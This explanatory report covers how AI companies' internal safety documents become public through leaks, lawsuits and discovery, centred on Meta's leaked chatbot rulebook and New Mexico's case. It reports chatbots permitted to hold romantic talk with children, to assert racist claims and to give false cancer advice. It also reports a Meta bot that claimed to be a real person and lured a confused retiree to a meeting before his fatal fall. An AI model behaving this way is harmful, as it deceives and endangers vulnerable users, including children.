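# Leaked chatbot policies and internal documents in AI product-harm lawsuits

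## How do a company's private safety documents become public, and how much does each kind prove?

Companies that run AI chatbots keep large private records of the risks to their users, including test results, rules for the contractors who grade a chatbot's answers, conversations that an automated system flagged, and emails in which staff argue over whether a product is ready. Since 2024, leaks, whistleblowers and lawsuits have made parts of these records public for four companies. Meta puts chatbots inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Character.AI lets people talk with invented or imitated characters, and Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The harms at issue are near-term: sexual talk with minors, emotional dependence, suicide, delusion and violence.

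The main disclosures and rulings, in order:

- July 2024: *The Washington Post* reports employees' complaints that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, then its newest model.
- October 2024: Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sues Character.AI and Google over her teenage son's suicide.
- August 2025: Reuters publishes passages from Meta's internal rulebook for chatbots.
- August 2025: The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI.
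- January 2026: Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families.
- January 2026: New Mexico's suit against Meta brings out emails about minors and companion chatbots, which play a persona for friendship or romance.
- February 2026: After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI discloses that it had banned the shooter's account the previous June.
- March 2026: A New Mexico jury orders Meta to pay $375 million over harm to children on its platforms.
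- May 2026: A court hears sworn testimony from OpenAI's former technology chief about a safety review.
- August 2026: A New Mexico judge adds $567 million and orders Meta to limit how its chatbots deal with children.
- December 2026: A federal judge in California orders the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI wanted sealed.

### The routes out

A leak is the simplest route. An employee or contractor gives a document to a reporter, who usually asks the company about it and publishes extracts. Readers depend on the reporter's choice of extracts and on whether the company confirms that the document is real, as Meta did with its rulebook. A whistleblower goes to a body that can act, such as a regulator or Congress, and may claim legal protection against retaliation. Frances Haugen, who copied Facebook's internal research in 2021, used both routes, giving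 it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*.

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is normally public from the day it is filed. It is often the most dramatic document in the case, because the plaintiff's lawyers write it to persuade. By then they have usually seen few of the company's own papers. In a suit over a death they may have the dead person's chats, but for what happened inside the company they rely on press reports, former employees and inference. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state brought against OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, alleges its facts "based on information and belief". This standard phrase means that the state's lawyers have some ground for believing the allegations, but no witness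 has yet sworn to them.

An exhibit is a document filed with a court or shown at trial, so readers can in principle check it for themselves, though most see only quotations from it. In September 2026, internal messages from OpenAI and Microsoft became public in the copyright suit that *The New York Times* and other news organisations brought against them. Katz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* that staff at both companies had privately warned that their products could replace journalism. The most quoted line came from a Microsoft director, who called the scraping of news for training perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". But in the press account that Moren (2026) reproduces in *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns*, the line is quoted from the news organisations,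 which chose which of the director's words to include.

Unlike a document, a witness must answer questions. Before trial, lawyers can question witnesses under oath in a deposition and may later play the recording in court. In May 2026, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the court saw a video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

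Evidence from one lawsuit can also be obtained in another. A journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, first surfaced in Musk's case. In March 2026, a judge in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to produce it there too, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reported.

Many regulators and state attorneys general can demand documents before anyone sues. Companies can resist, as OpenAI did when it asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Documents that investigators collect may stay confidential for years, or become public only when the state files a case.

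### Discovery, step by step

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. It is the main way a private person can force a company to disclose its files, and it is slow.

The process starts when the plaintiffs list the documents they want, name the employees whose files the company should search (called custodians) and propose a period to cover. In product cases, they generally seek evidence of what the company knew about a danger and which safer designs it considered before launch. *Litigating Platform Design* (2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute survey of ten technology suits, shows this pattern, though none of the suits were about chatbots. The choice of dates and custodians determines which files the company searches. In the consolidated federal suits over teenagers and social media, Meta offered to search back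 to 2015 in general and to 2008 for particular features. The court set the start at 2006 for Facebook's News Feed and at 2012 for anything it had not listed. YouTube wanted to search only its current chief executive's files, and the court added his predecessor's.

The company then objects that the request is irrelevant, too costly for what the case is worth, or a threat to trade secrets or users' privacy. Judges sometimes want proof, and when Snap argued that one extra search term might crash its document system, the court told it to get statements from its vendor confirming the burden. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected on privacy grounds to producing 20 million ChatGPT conversations and said that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the news organisations' claims about copied output. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles pretrial disputes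 in that case, held that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users, given that the logs carried no identifying details and a protective order was in place, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order to produce the logs in January 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026).

Privilege is the most important objection to disclosing safety documents, because companies include lawyers in so many safety discussions. Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that were made for the purpose of legal advice and kept confidential. A company that withholds a document on this ground must list its author, recipients, date and subject in a log. If the other side disputes the entry, the judge can read the document in private and decide whether it is privileged.

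OpenAI lost most of such a dispute on 1 October 2025. Authors and publishers wanted the messages in which its staff discussed deleting books from Library Genesis, a website of pirated copies. OpenAI had withheld an entire ten-person conversation on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Wang read it and found that the vast majority of the messages contained no request for legal advice. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) reprints the passage, in which she quotes an earlier ruling: "Counsel does not once weigh in." A lawyer had only renamed the channel, from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", and she held that a change of title is not privileged.

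The same order also covered Slack messages about "model safety and training", which OpenAI had withheld on the ground that they contained earlier legal advice. The discovery lawyer Phil Favro explains in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* that Wang found messages in which employees considered not following their lawyers' advice but did not state what it was. Privilege did not cover these messages because they revealed no advice. Wang also reviewed each message in a channel that OpenAI's general counsel had set up for legal questions, and refused to treat the whole channel as privileged. OpenAI could still withhold messages that set out counsel's own legal concerns about safety and training.

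Workday, which sells hiring software, argued in a discrimination case that its audits of a screening tool were privileged because lawyers had directed them. The court agreed and said the plaintiffs might find the same information in other documents. A chatbot company that runs its safety tests through its legal department could try the same argument.

A company can lose a valid privilege by disclosing the advice or relying on it as a defence, and the privilege never protects communications meant to further a crime or fraud. In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege over its lawyers' messages about the deleted books, partly because its outside counsel had told the plaintiffs that the datasets were deleted "due to their non-use". Stein (2026) set that ruling aside in *Opinion & Order*. He reasoned that the remark about non-use revealed no legal advice, and that a company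 does not claim good faith merely by denying that it infringed wilfully. Both judges found insufficient grounds to apply the crime-fraud exception. Stein's decision concerned the lawyers' messages and did not change the October order.

When a company loses a privilege fight, the document goes to the opposing lawyers, not the public. It is normally covered by a protective order, which sorts documents into tiers of confidentiality and limits who may read each tier. Disputes over these tiers can be petty. For example, Google opposed letting the plaintiffs' own expert, a computer science professor, see confidential material about how it stores location data, and the court had to authorise access.

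A document is more likely to become public once a lawyer attaches it to a motion, because court filings are public by default. If the protective order covers the document, the lawyer asks to file it under seal and puts a redacted version on the public docket, which is why so many briefs in these cases have their most interesting paragraphs blacked out. Someone, perhaps the other party or a newspaper with no stake in the suit, then has to press for the document to be unsealed. The burden falls on whoever wants secrecy, and it is usually heavier for evidence on the merits than for papers attached to a procedural dispute. In the December 2026 order, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons for a blanket seal, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

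Discovery can only produce documents that still exist, so the absence of a memo about some danger is weak evidence either way. TikTok kept deleting certain data after 14 days while it was being sued over privacy, and the court refused to punish it, partly because the plaintiffs could not show that the lost data would have differed from the sample they already had. In the copyright litigation, the news organisations have accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles, an accusation that Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported when they asked for sanctions.

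### A scale of evidence

How a claim became public is only a rough guide to how credible it is. Five grades of evidence recur in these cases, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Court finding | A judge or jury heard both sides and held the fact proved, in most civil cases as more likely than not | An appeal can undo it, and it answers only the question the court had to decide |
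| Authenticated document | The company's people wrote it: the company confirmed it, produced it in discovery, or failed to keep it out at trial | It may be a draft, an excerpt or one employee's opinion, and a written rule is no proof of what a chatbot did |
| Sworn testimony | A named person accepts the risk of prosecution for lying | Memory fades, and witnesses have grudges and interests |
| Anonymous account in an established outlet | Reporters know who the source is and stake their name on the story | Readers cannot judge the source's motive or vantage point |
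| Plaintiff's allegation | One side says it will prove this | Nobody has tested it yet |

The order of the middle grades is debatable. Documents rank above testimony here because people usually write them before there is a lawsuit to win, but a frank witness can be stronger evidence than an ambiguous email. A spokesperson's denial is an unsworn statement by an interested party, so it deserves about as much weight as an allegation. An admission that hurts the company deserves much more, as when OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the killings.

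Early in a case, the defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it, and the judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true when deciding. A judge who lets the suit proceed has decided that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if it happened, but has not found any facts. These rulings are often misunderstood. Orders about discovery and sealing likewise decide only who gets to see a document, even if headlines suggest more.

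Claims can move up or down this scale as a case proceeds. New Mexico's case against Meta began in 2023 as allegations in a complaint. In March 2026, jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The verdict moved those claims to the top of the scale. Meta has said it will appeal, and a reversal would move them back down, though any internal documents in evidence would be just as authentic as before. The verdict was about Meta's social platforms, so a person who cites it as proof that Meta's chatbots harmed children is only making an allegation.

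The dispute over OpenAI's pirated books shows how a claim can be only partly proven. OpenAI's own lawyers disclosed that it deleted the datasets in mid-2022, so the deletion is not in dispute. The plaintiffs want to prove why it did so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (2025) reports that they had some of the staff messages by 10 October 2025. The November ruling would have given them the lawyers' messages as well, but Stein's decision denied them those messages, and the motive was still an allegation.

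### The two kinds of lawsuit

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective design or a missing warning. The plaintiff, usually an injured user or a bereaved family, must show that a safer design was feasible or that the company failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. They must also show that the defect or missing warning caused the harm. Many families add a claim of negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care. The law developed around cars and drugs, and courts in the social media cases have had to consider whether an algorithm or an age check can be defective in the way a brake can. Internal documents matter because they show what the company knew and which alternatives it rejected. Plaintiffs sometimes request documents about foreign versions of a product because a company that already runs a safer version abroad can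 hardly argue that the design isn't feasible.

A consumer-protection suit usually comes from a state, which alleges that a company deceived the public or acted unfairly. The state's case mainly compares what the company told people with what it knew. In many states, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that any particular person was harmed, and can seek penalties and court orders that change the product. New Mexico sued Meta under a 1970 consumer law. In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy and related matters (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*), and the penalty was $25 billion (PBS News, *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026). That case did not involve chatbots, but a state could challenge a company's public assurances about chatbot safety in the same way.

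Defendants rely mainly on three arguments. The first is Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else supplied. It has protected social networks for decades, but it is harder to apply to chatbots because the company's own model generates the reply. Plaintiffs argue that nobody else supplied the material. Companies can respond that the user's prompts and other people's writing shaped the output.

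The free-speech defence relies on the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak. Companies argue that punishing them for what a chatbot wrote punishes expression. Plaintiffs reply that they are attacking design choices, such as a missing age check or a system that keeps a suicidal user talking. Both defences can affect a case as early as discovery. In the social media litigation, companies argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred discovery into features such as recommendation algorithms.

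Causation is often the hardest defence for plaintiffs to overcome. A person who dies by suicide or commits a violent act has usually had other troubles, and courts have traditionally been slow to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate act. A memo can prove that executives knew of a risk, but not that the risk caused a particular user's death. Plaintiffs need the user's conversations with the chatbot, medical records and expert witnesses to show that. A state suing over deception can often avoid this problem, which is one reason internal documents may hurt a company more in a consumer-protection case than in a family's lawsuit.

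### Why a settlement keeps documents hidden

Most civil suits settle, and a settlement before trial stops the process at whatever stage it has reached. Documents that the company has produced but nobody has filed stay under the protective order, which commonly requires the other side to return or destroy them. No further motions will include them as attachments, and no witness will have to explain them in open court. Pending disputes also end. In the suit over Google's location data, the court was still considering a dispute over what counted as "location information", and therefore what Google had to hand over, when the parties reported a settlement and the court closed the dispute. The agreement itself is often confidential and usually contains no admission, so the plaintiff's account remains an allegation. Character.AI and Google settled with the families in January 2026, before any jury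 had heard the evidence.

Documents already on the docket are a partial exception, since an outsider can still ask the judge to unseal them. The other exception is when a plaintiff bargains for publication, as Minnesota did in its 1998 settlement with the cigarette makers, which required them to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. A grieving family facing years of appeals has less reason than a state to hold out for publication.

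## What did Meta's leaked chatbot rulebook allow?

Meta's chatbot rulebook became public through Reuters rather than a lawsuit. Early in August 2025, Reuters sent the company questions about an internal document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", and on 14 August it published extracts. The document ran to more than 200 pages and covered Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, as well as the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. These content standards told employees and contractors which outputs to accept when building and training the bots. According to the Reuters story, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document recorded that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

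Meta confirmed that the document was real, but the public has only the extracts that Reuters chose, presumably because they were the most startling. Reuters did not name its source or report how long the rules had been in force. The document also included a caveat that an acceptable output was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

### How a rulebook shapes a model

The model behind a chatbot first learns to predict text by training on a huge amount of writing. The developer then adjusts its behaviour using human judgements. Typically, graders read a prompt and one or more possible replies, and mark each reply against written guidelines. The developer trains the model to produce more replies like those that passed and fewer like those that failed. The developer can also use the marks to train a separate filter that blocks bad replies before users see them. Without shared guidelines,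 graders would apply different standards, and the model would learn inconsistent behaviour.

Each entry in Meta's standards gave a sample prompt, some responses marked acceptable or unacceptable, and the reasoning, according to *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* (Bellan, 2025). Contractors do much of the grading. Smith (2025) reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that workers hired through Alignerr and Outlier review people's real conversations with Meta's bots, which sometimes include names and phone numbers. Hundreds of contractors on a Meta project also posed as teenagers to test how rival chatbots handled suicide, drugs and sex, according to *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026).

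The drafters' caveat was fair in that a grader who marks a reply acceptable isn't recommending it. But if graders pass a certain kind of reply, training won't discourage it, and if users enjoy such replies, training for engagement as well may encourage them. How closely Meta followed the standard training method is not public, so an entry in the standards shows what Meta told its graders to pass, not how often a bot wrote anything similar.

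In a blog post on the leak, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that he understood why Meta kept the document confidential but was also frustrated by it. He considers such rulebooks some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave.

### The rules on children

The most quoted rule reads, "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Bellan also reported a rule that made it unacceptable to "describe sexual actions to a child when roleplaying". Together, these rules let a bot play a child's romantic partner as long as it did not describe sexual actions. In one entry, a user who mentions being in high school addresses the bot as a lover. The reply marked acceptable describes physical intimacy and promises lasting love.

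A second set of rules covered how a bot could describe a child's looks. Graders were to accept descriptions of a child as attractive, and one entry approved a reply that called the body of a shirtless eight-year-old a masterpiece. But a bot could not describe a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable. Reuters quoted no matching limit for those aged 13 to 17, who are allowed to use Meta's chatbots, though the full document may have contained one.

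It was reasonable for Meta's rulebook to include an entry about an eight-year-old, even though the company says it doesn't admit children that young. Young children lie about their age, and graders need to know what to do when one turns up. One senator later criticized Meta for the apparent inconsistency, but the problem is the answer Meta approved.

### Race, false claims, medicine and violence

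The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of "protected characteristics", which include race. Under the exception, Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The sample reply that Bellan reproduced cited IQ tests and ended by calling the claim a fact, so the bot was endorsing the claim as well as arguing for it on request.

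The standards allowed some false content if it carried a disclaimer. A bot could write an article alleging that a living British royal had chlamydia, a claim the standards labelled "verifiably false", if it added that the information was untrue.

The standards barred bots from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend". But *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a companion Reuters story (Horwitz, 2025), quoted an entry that allowed a bot to describe healing crystals as the typical treatment for Stage 4 colon cancer, which has spread to other organs. The drafters knew this was wrong and explained that "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". A bot might therefore have broken the rules by recommending chemotherapy, but not by making this dangerous false claim about crystals. The only protection in the crystal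 example was the general notice at the start of each chat that information may be inaccurate.

The rules on images were more conventional, with most of the lines drawn at gore and nudity:

- For the prompt "kids fighting", Meta AI could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic picture of one girl impaling another.
- For a request to show a man disembowelling a woman, it could show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not using it.
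- Pictures of adults being punched or kicked were acceptable, "even the elderly", as long as they stopped short of death or gore.
- For public figures, the example was Taylor Swift. Meta AI was to refuse two sexualised requests outright. It could deflect a third, for a topless picture with her hands covering her breasts, by showing her holding an enormous fish.

The fish example also shows how retelling can distort a leak. Bellan took it to mean the bot could draw Swift topless with a fish in place of her hands, but Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told her the guidelines "were NOT permitting nude images". The wording Global News published supports Stone, because it presents the fish picture as a way to refuse the request.

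Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material, such as the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post something troubling and a company that produces the material itself. In her view, the law has not settled what follows from the difference, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question". The rules may look as they do partly because social media companies have spent years writing rulebooks for moderators, in which "acceptable" means only that a user's post can stay up. It is easy to recognise a free-speech case for leaving up a user's ugly argument about race, even if one rejects it, but much harder to see why a company's own product should write one. The same distinction is central to the dispute over whether Section 230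 covers chatbots.

### A retiree's death

According to Horwitz's companion story, the rulebook placed no restrictions on bots telling users they were real people or proposing to meet in person.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, had never recovered his mental focus after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. He began chatting on Facebook Messenger with a chatbot called "Big sis Billie". Meta had introduced the original Billie in 2023 as an older-sister character with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. Within a year it dropped that version, along with 27 other characters, but kept a variant of Billie with a different face. Users make most of the chatbots on Meta's platforms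 from a template, but Meta created this one itself.

His family gave Reuters the transcript, which is only about a thousand words long. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the bot's replies quickly turned flirtatious. He told it he'd had a stroke and was confused. By Reuters' reading, he never asked for romantic roleplay, and when the bot confessed feelings for him, he suggested they wait and meet first. The bot then proposed a meeting. He repeatedly asked whether the bot was real, and it assured him that it was and gave him a New York street address and a door code. A notice at the top of the chat said the messages were AI-generated, but the bot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name, close to a blue check mark like the ones Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

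On the evening of 25 March 2025, he set off for the train with a suitcase, although his family tried to stop him. He fell near a car park at Rutgers University, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it let bots claim to be real or start romantic conversations. It did say that the bot was not Jenner and did not claim to be her.

The transcript is strong evidence of what the bot wrote, but weaker evidence of what caused his death. His family says he left home that night because of the invitation, but he was already ill and died of a fall. No court had tested the family's account when Reuters published it. The link to the rulebook is also indirect. Graders had little reason to fail replies that the rulebook didn't prohibit, but nobody has shown how Billie in particular was trained. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter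 tried Billie and other Meta characters and found that they still suggested meetings and claimed to be real, so a one-off malfunction is an unlikely explanation.

### Meta's reply, and whether the passages were an error

Stone confirmed that the document was authentic. He said Meta was revising it and had removed the passages that allowed bots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. He said such conversations should never have been allowed and that the examples and notes "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibit content that sexualises children and sexualised roleplay between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. The other passages Reuters had raised were unchanged, including those that let bots give false information or conduct romantic roleplay with adults. Meta had no comment on the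 examples about race, the British royal, Swift or violence, and it declined to provide the updated document. Sarah Gardner of Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, told Bellan that Meta should publish the new guidelines if it had really fixed the problem.

Stone described the "error" more specifically to Bellan, saying that mistaken "notes and annotations were added to the underlying document". If someone added them after the lawyers and the chief ethicist had signed off, the approvals would not cover them. Even if the notes were already there, a senior person who approves a 200-page document may not have read every example. The recorded approvals therefore don't prove that the chief ethicist endorsed the line about romance with children.

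They do make the explanation harder to accept without more evidence. The passages on children do not look like stray notes. They included a general permission, a matching prohibition on describing sexual acts, a separate limit for children under 13, and worked examples for both, so whoever wrote them had thought about where to set the limits. The passages also fit what employees told Horwitz. Current and former staff said the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious with companions and complained that safety restrictions made the bots boring. These accounts are anonymous, and Meta did not comment on them. Meta's internal emails about companions, which surfaced later in New Mexico, are better evidence on this point.

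The policy that Stone cited may not have conflicted with much of the rulebook. It banned "sexualized" roleplay, and a drafter who read that word narrowly could have thought the policy allowed romance short of a sexual act. Stone's admission about enforcement also looks different, because a contractor who followed the standards would have passed replies that Stone said the company's policies prohibited.

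Meta's account changed again within weeks. At the end of August, it announced that it was training its bots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* reported that Meta acknowledged its bots had been allowed to discuss these subjects with teens. A spokeswoman, Stephanie Otway, conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). The admission does not directly contradict Stone, because a bot can talk to a teenager about a crush without playing the teenager's lover. But calling the guidelines inadequate goes further than saying that a good policy had a few wrong notes attached.

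The document's edit history would probably settle the matter, by showing who added the passages and whether the approvals came before or after.

### What the senators asked for, and what they got

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on crime, asked Zuckerberg for this history the day after the story appeared. Hawley (2025) demanded every draft, marked-up copy and final version of the standards, with regional variants and whatever came before and after them. He also wanted records of how the removals were decided, a list of the products that the standards governed, and any incident reports that mentioned minors, in-person meetings or medical advice. He set a deadline of 19 September and ordered Meta to preserve its records. In a U.S. Senate letter of 19 August 2025, Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked which people or teams had to approve the original policies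 for users under 18.

Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots. On 8 September 2025, Markey (2025) asked again and requested a copy of the standards. He asked how examples get into the document and who approves them, which is the weak point in the "error" account. He also asked whether the staff who try to provoke bad behaviour from the bots use the document. His letter quotes an earlier reply in which Meta said it was "imperative" to build models on data from teens as well as adults.

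Hawley's investigation produced little. Zuckerberg declined an invitation to testify, and on 18 September Hawley sent document requests to Meta, Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, due 17 October, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation* reported that Meta missed the first deadline, blamed a technical issue and then began handing over documents. BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, a company blog and so a weaker source, also reports that Meta handed over only some of the documents, and that Hawley then raised the possibility of subpoenas. Neither account establishes that the Senate received the drafts or the records of how decisions were made.

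In March 2026, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) complained that Meta had failed to respond fully to five earlier letters. Those letters dealt with other matters, including advertising aimed at teenagers, a virtual-reality platform and China, so the complaint is not evidence about the chatbot rulebook either way. Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reported that New Mexico was meanwhile seeking chatbot records through its lawsuit and alleged that Meta would not produce them in full.

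### The revised guidelines

In September 2025, a second leak revealed some of what Meta had declined to release. Business Insider obtained guidelines that contractors were reportedly using to train the chatbots, and published an excerpt. It is unclear whether these were a new edition of the 200-page standards or a separate document for contractors, so any comparison is approximate. The fullest quotations are in Creative Collaboration's *Meta has new safety guardrails for kids talking to its AI chatbots* (2025), which reproduces a Mashable article.

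| Subject | Standards that Reuters saw | Guidelines that Business Insider obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Romance with a minor | "Romantic or sensual" conversation acceptable; describing sexual acts in roleplay barred | Romantic roleplay and flirtation barred if the user is a minor or asks the bot to play one |
| Descriptions of a child | Praise for a child's attractiveness acceptable; sexual desirability barred for under-13s | Sexualised descriptions of any minor barred |
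| Advice to a minor on physical affection | No rule quoted | Barred, even for holding hands or hugging |
| Romance in fiction | No rule quoted | Acceptable if "non-sexual and non-sensual" and neither the bot nor the user is a character |
| Child sexual abuse as a topic | No rule quoted | Information acceptable; content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" abuse barred |

The biggest change is that the new guidelines restrict the bot's role, while the earlier standards were based only on how explicit its words were. The bot can tell a teenager a story in the style of *Romeo and Juliet*, but it can't play Romeo opposite the teenager. This rule is also easier for graders to apply, because it is usually obvious whether the user is a character in the story, while "sensual" is a matter of taste. The new guidelines also define "discuss", which contractors might otherwise have argued over, as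 providing information "without visualization", so a bot can explain abuse but not depict it.

The later rules still mention the age of 13, according to Fox News. Its summary lists both a ban on sexualising children under 13 in any way and a ban on roleplay that portrays anyone under 18. The younger limit may have been left over from the earlier text.

Stone's description of Meta's policy also changed. In August he told Reuters that the policy prohibited "sexualized role play between adults and minors". When Business Insider later asked about the new guidelines, he said the policy prohibited sexualised or romantic roleplay involving minors. The second description added romantic roleplay, which the leaked standards had allowed.

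All of these rules depend on the bot knowing or suspecting that it is talking to a minor. Markey had asked whether a bot would stop or flag a conversation if a user claimed to be under 13, but the published parts of the new guidelines don't address this. They also don't cover adults, for whom Meta had left romantic roleplay in place. In November 2026, *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) reported that Meta's newer chatbot, Muse, was sexting while roleplaying as real people, and that it encouraged a user who was testing whether it would stop.

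## What did Meta's emails show about minors and companion chatbots, and what did the court do?

Internal Meta messages from early 2024 became public on 26 January 2026 in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. They partly show who at Meta wanted chatbots to be able to romance minors, which the leaked rulebook telling graders what to accept did not. In the messages, Meta's child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots that played minors. Other employees reported that Mark Zuckerberg wanted looser rules than his staff had proposed, though he wrote none of the messages the state cited.

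### How chatbots entered the case

New Mexico's lawsuit was mainly about Facebook and Instagram. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed it in December 2023, before Meta released the companion chatbots that the messages discuss. His investigators set up decoy accounts for children aged 14 and younger, and the accounts received sexually explicit images and posts even when they had shown no interest in them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*. The state also alleged that Meta failed to detect a decoy account for a fictional mother who offered her 13-year-old daughter for trafficking. To get around Section 230, the state sued over how Meta designed and maintained its products rather than over what users posted, the New Mexico Department of Justice later explained in a briefing.

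In a filing of 10 October 2025, Meta opposed the state's request for chatbot records, arguing that chatbots were outside the scope of the case. It called the request "entirely infeasible" because only two months of fact discovery remained and the trial was four months away. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November, but that it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce. Meta had a fair point about timing, but the state was accusing it of misleading families about the safety of its apps, and by then the chatbots were part of those apps. Chatbots were not officially at issue in the California lawsuits over addictive social media design, which were also nearing trial.

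Meta then asked the judge to bar any mention of chatbots at the trial. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had defended Meta, called this and some of its other requests "quite aggressive" in Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026). He added that Meta might have had a specific reason outsiders could not see. The messages became public five days after the article appeared.

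### The messages, in date order

The public knows these messages mainly through lines Reuters selected from documents that the state's lawyers chose to cite. The fullest version of the Reuters report is Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026).

In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that "creating and marketing a product that creates U18 [under 18] romantic AI's for adults" was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, replied that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating these companions because "it sexualizes minors". Their quoted objections concern chatbots that play minors for adult users, not chatbots that romance real teenagers, which the leaked rulebook allowed.

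In February 2024, an employee whose name is redacted passed on word that Zuckerberg wanted to block companions from "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that he thought adults should not be able to interact with "U18 AIs for romance purposes".

According to a meeting summary from 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". The published extracts do not include the original proposal, so it is unclear how much he wanted to loosen the restrictions or whether the change affected teenagers.

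In March 2024, two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", meaning the generative AI features, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing "Mark's decision". This is weaker evidence about Zuckerberg than the February message appears to be, because the employee was repeating what other managers had said about him. The employees also described work inside their own company on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use.

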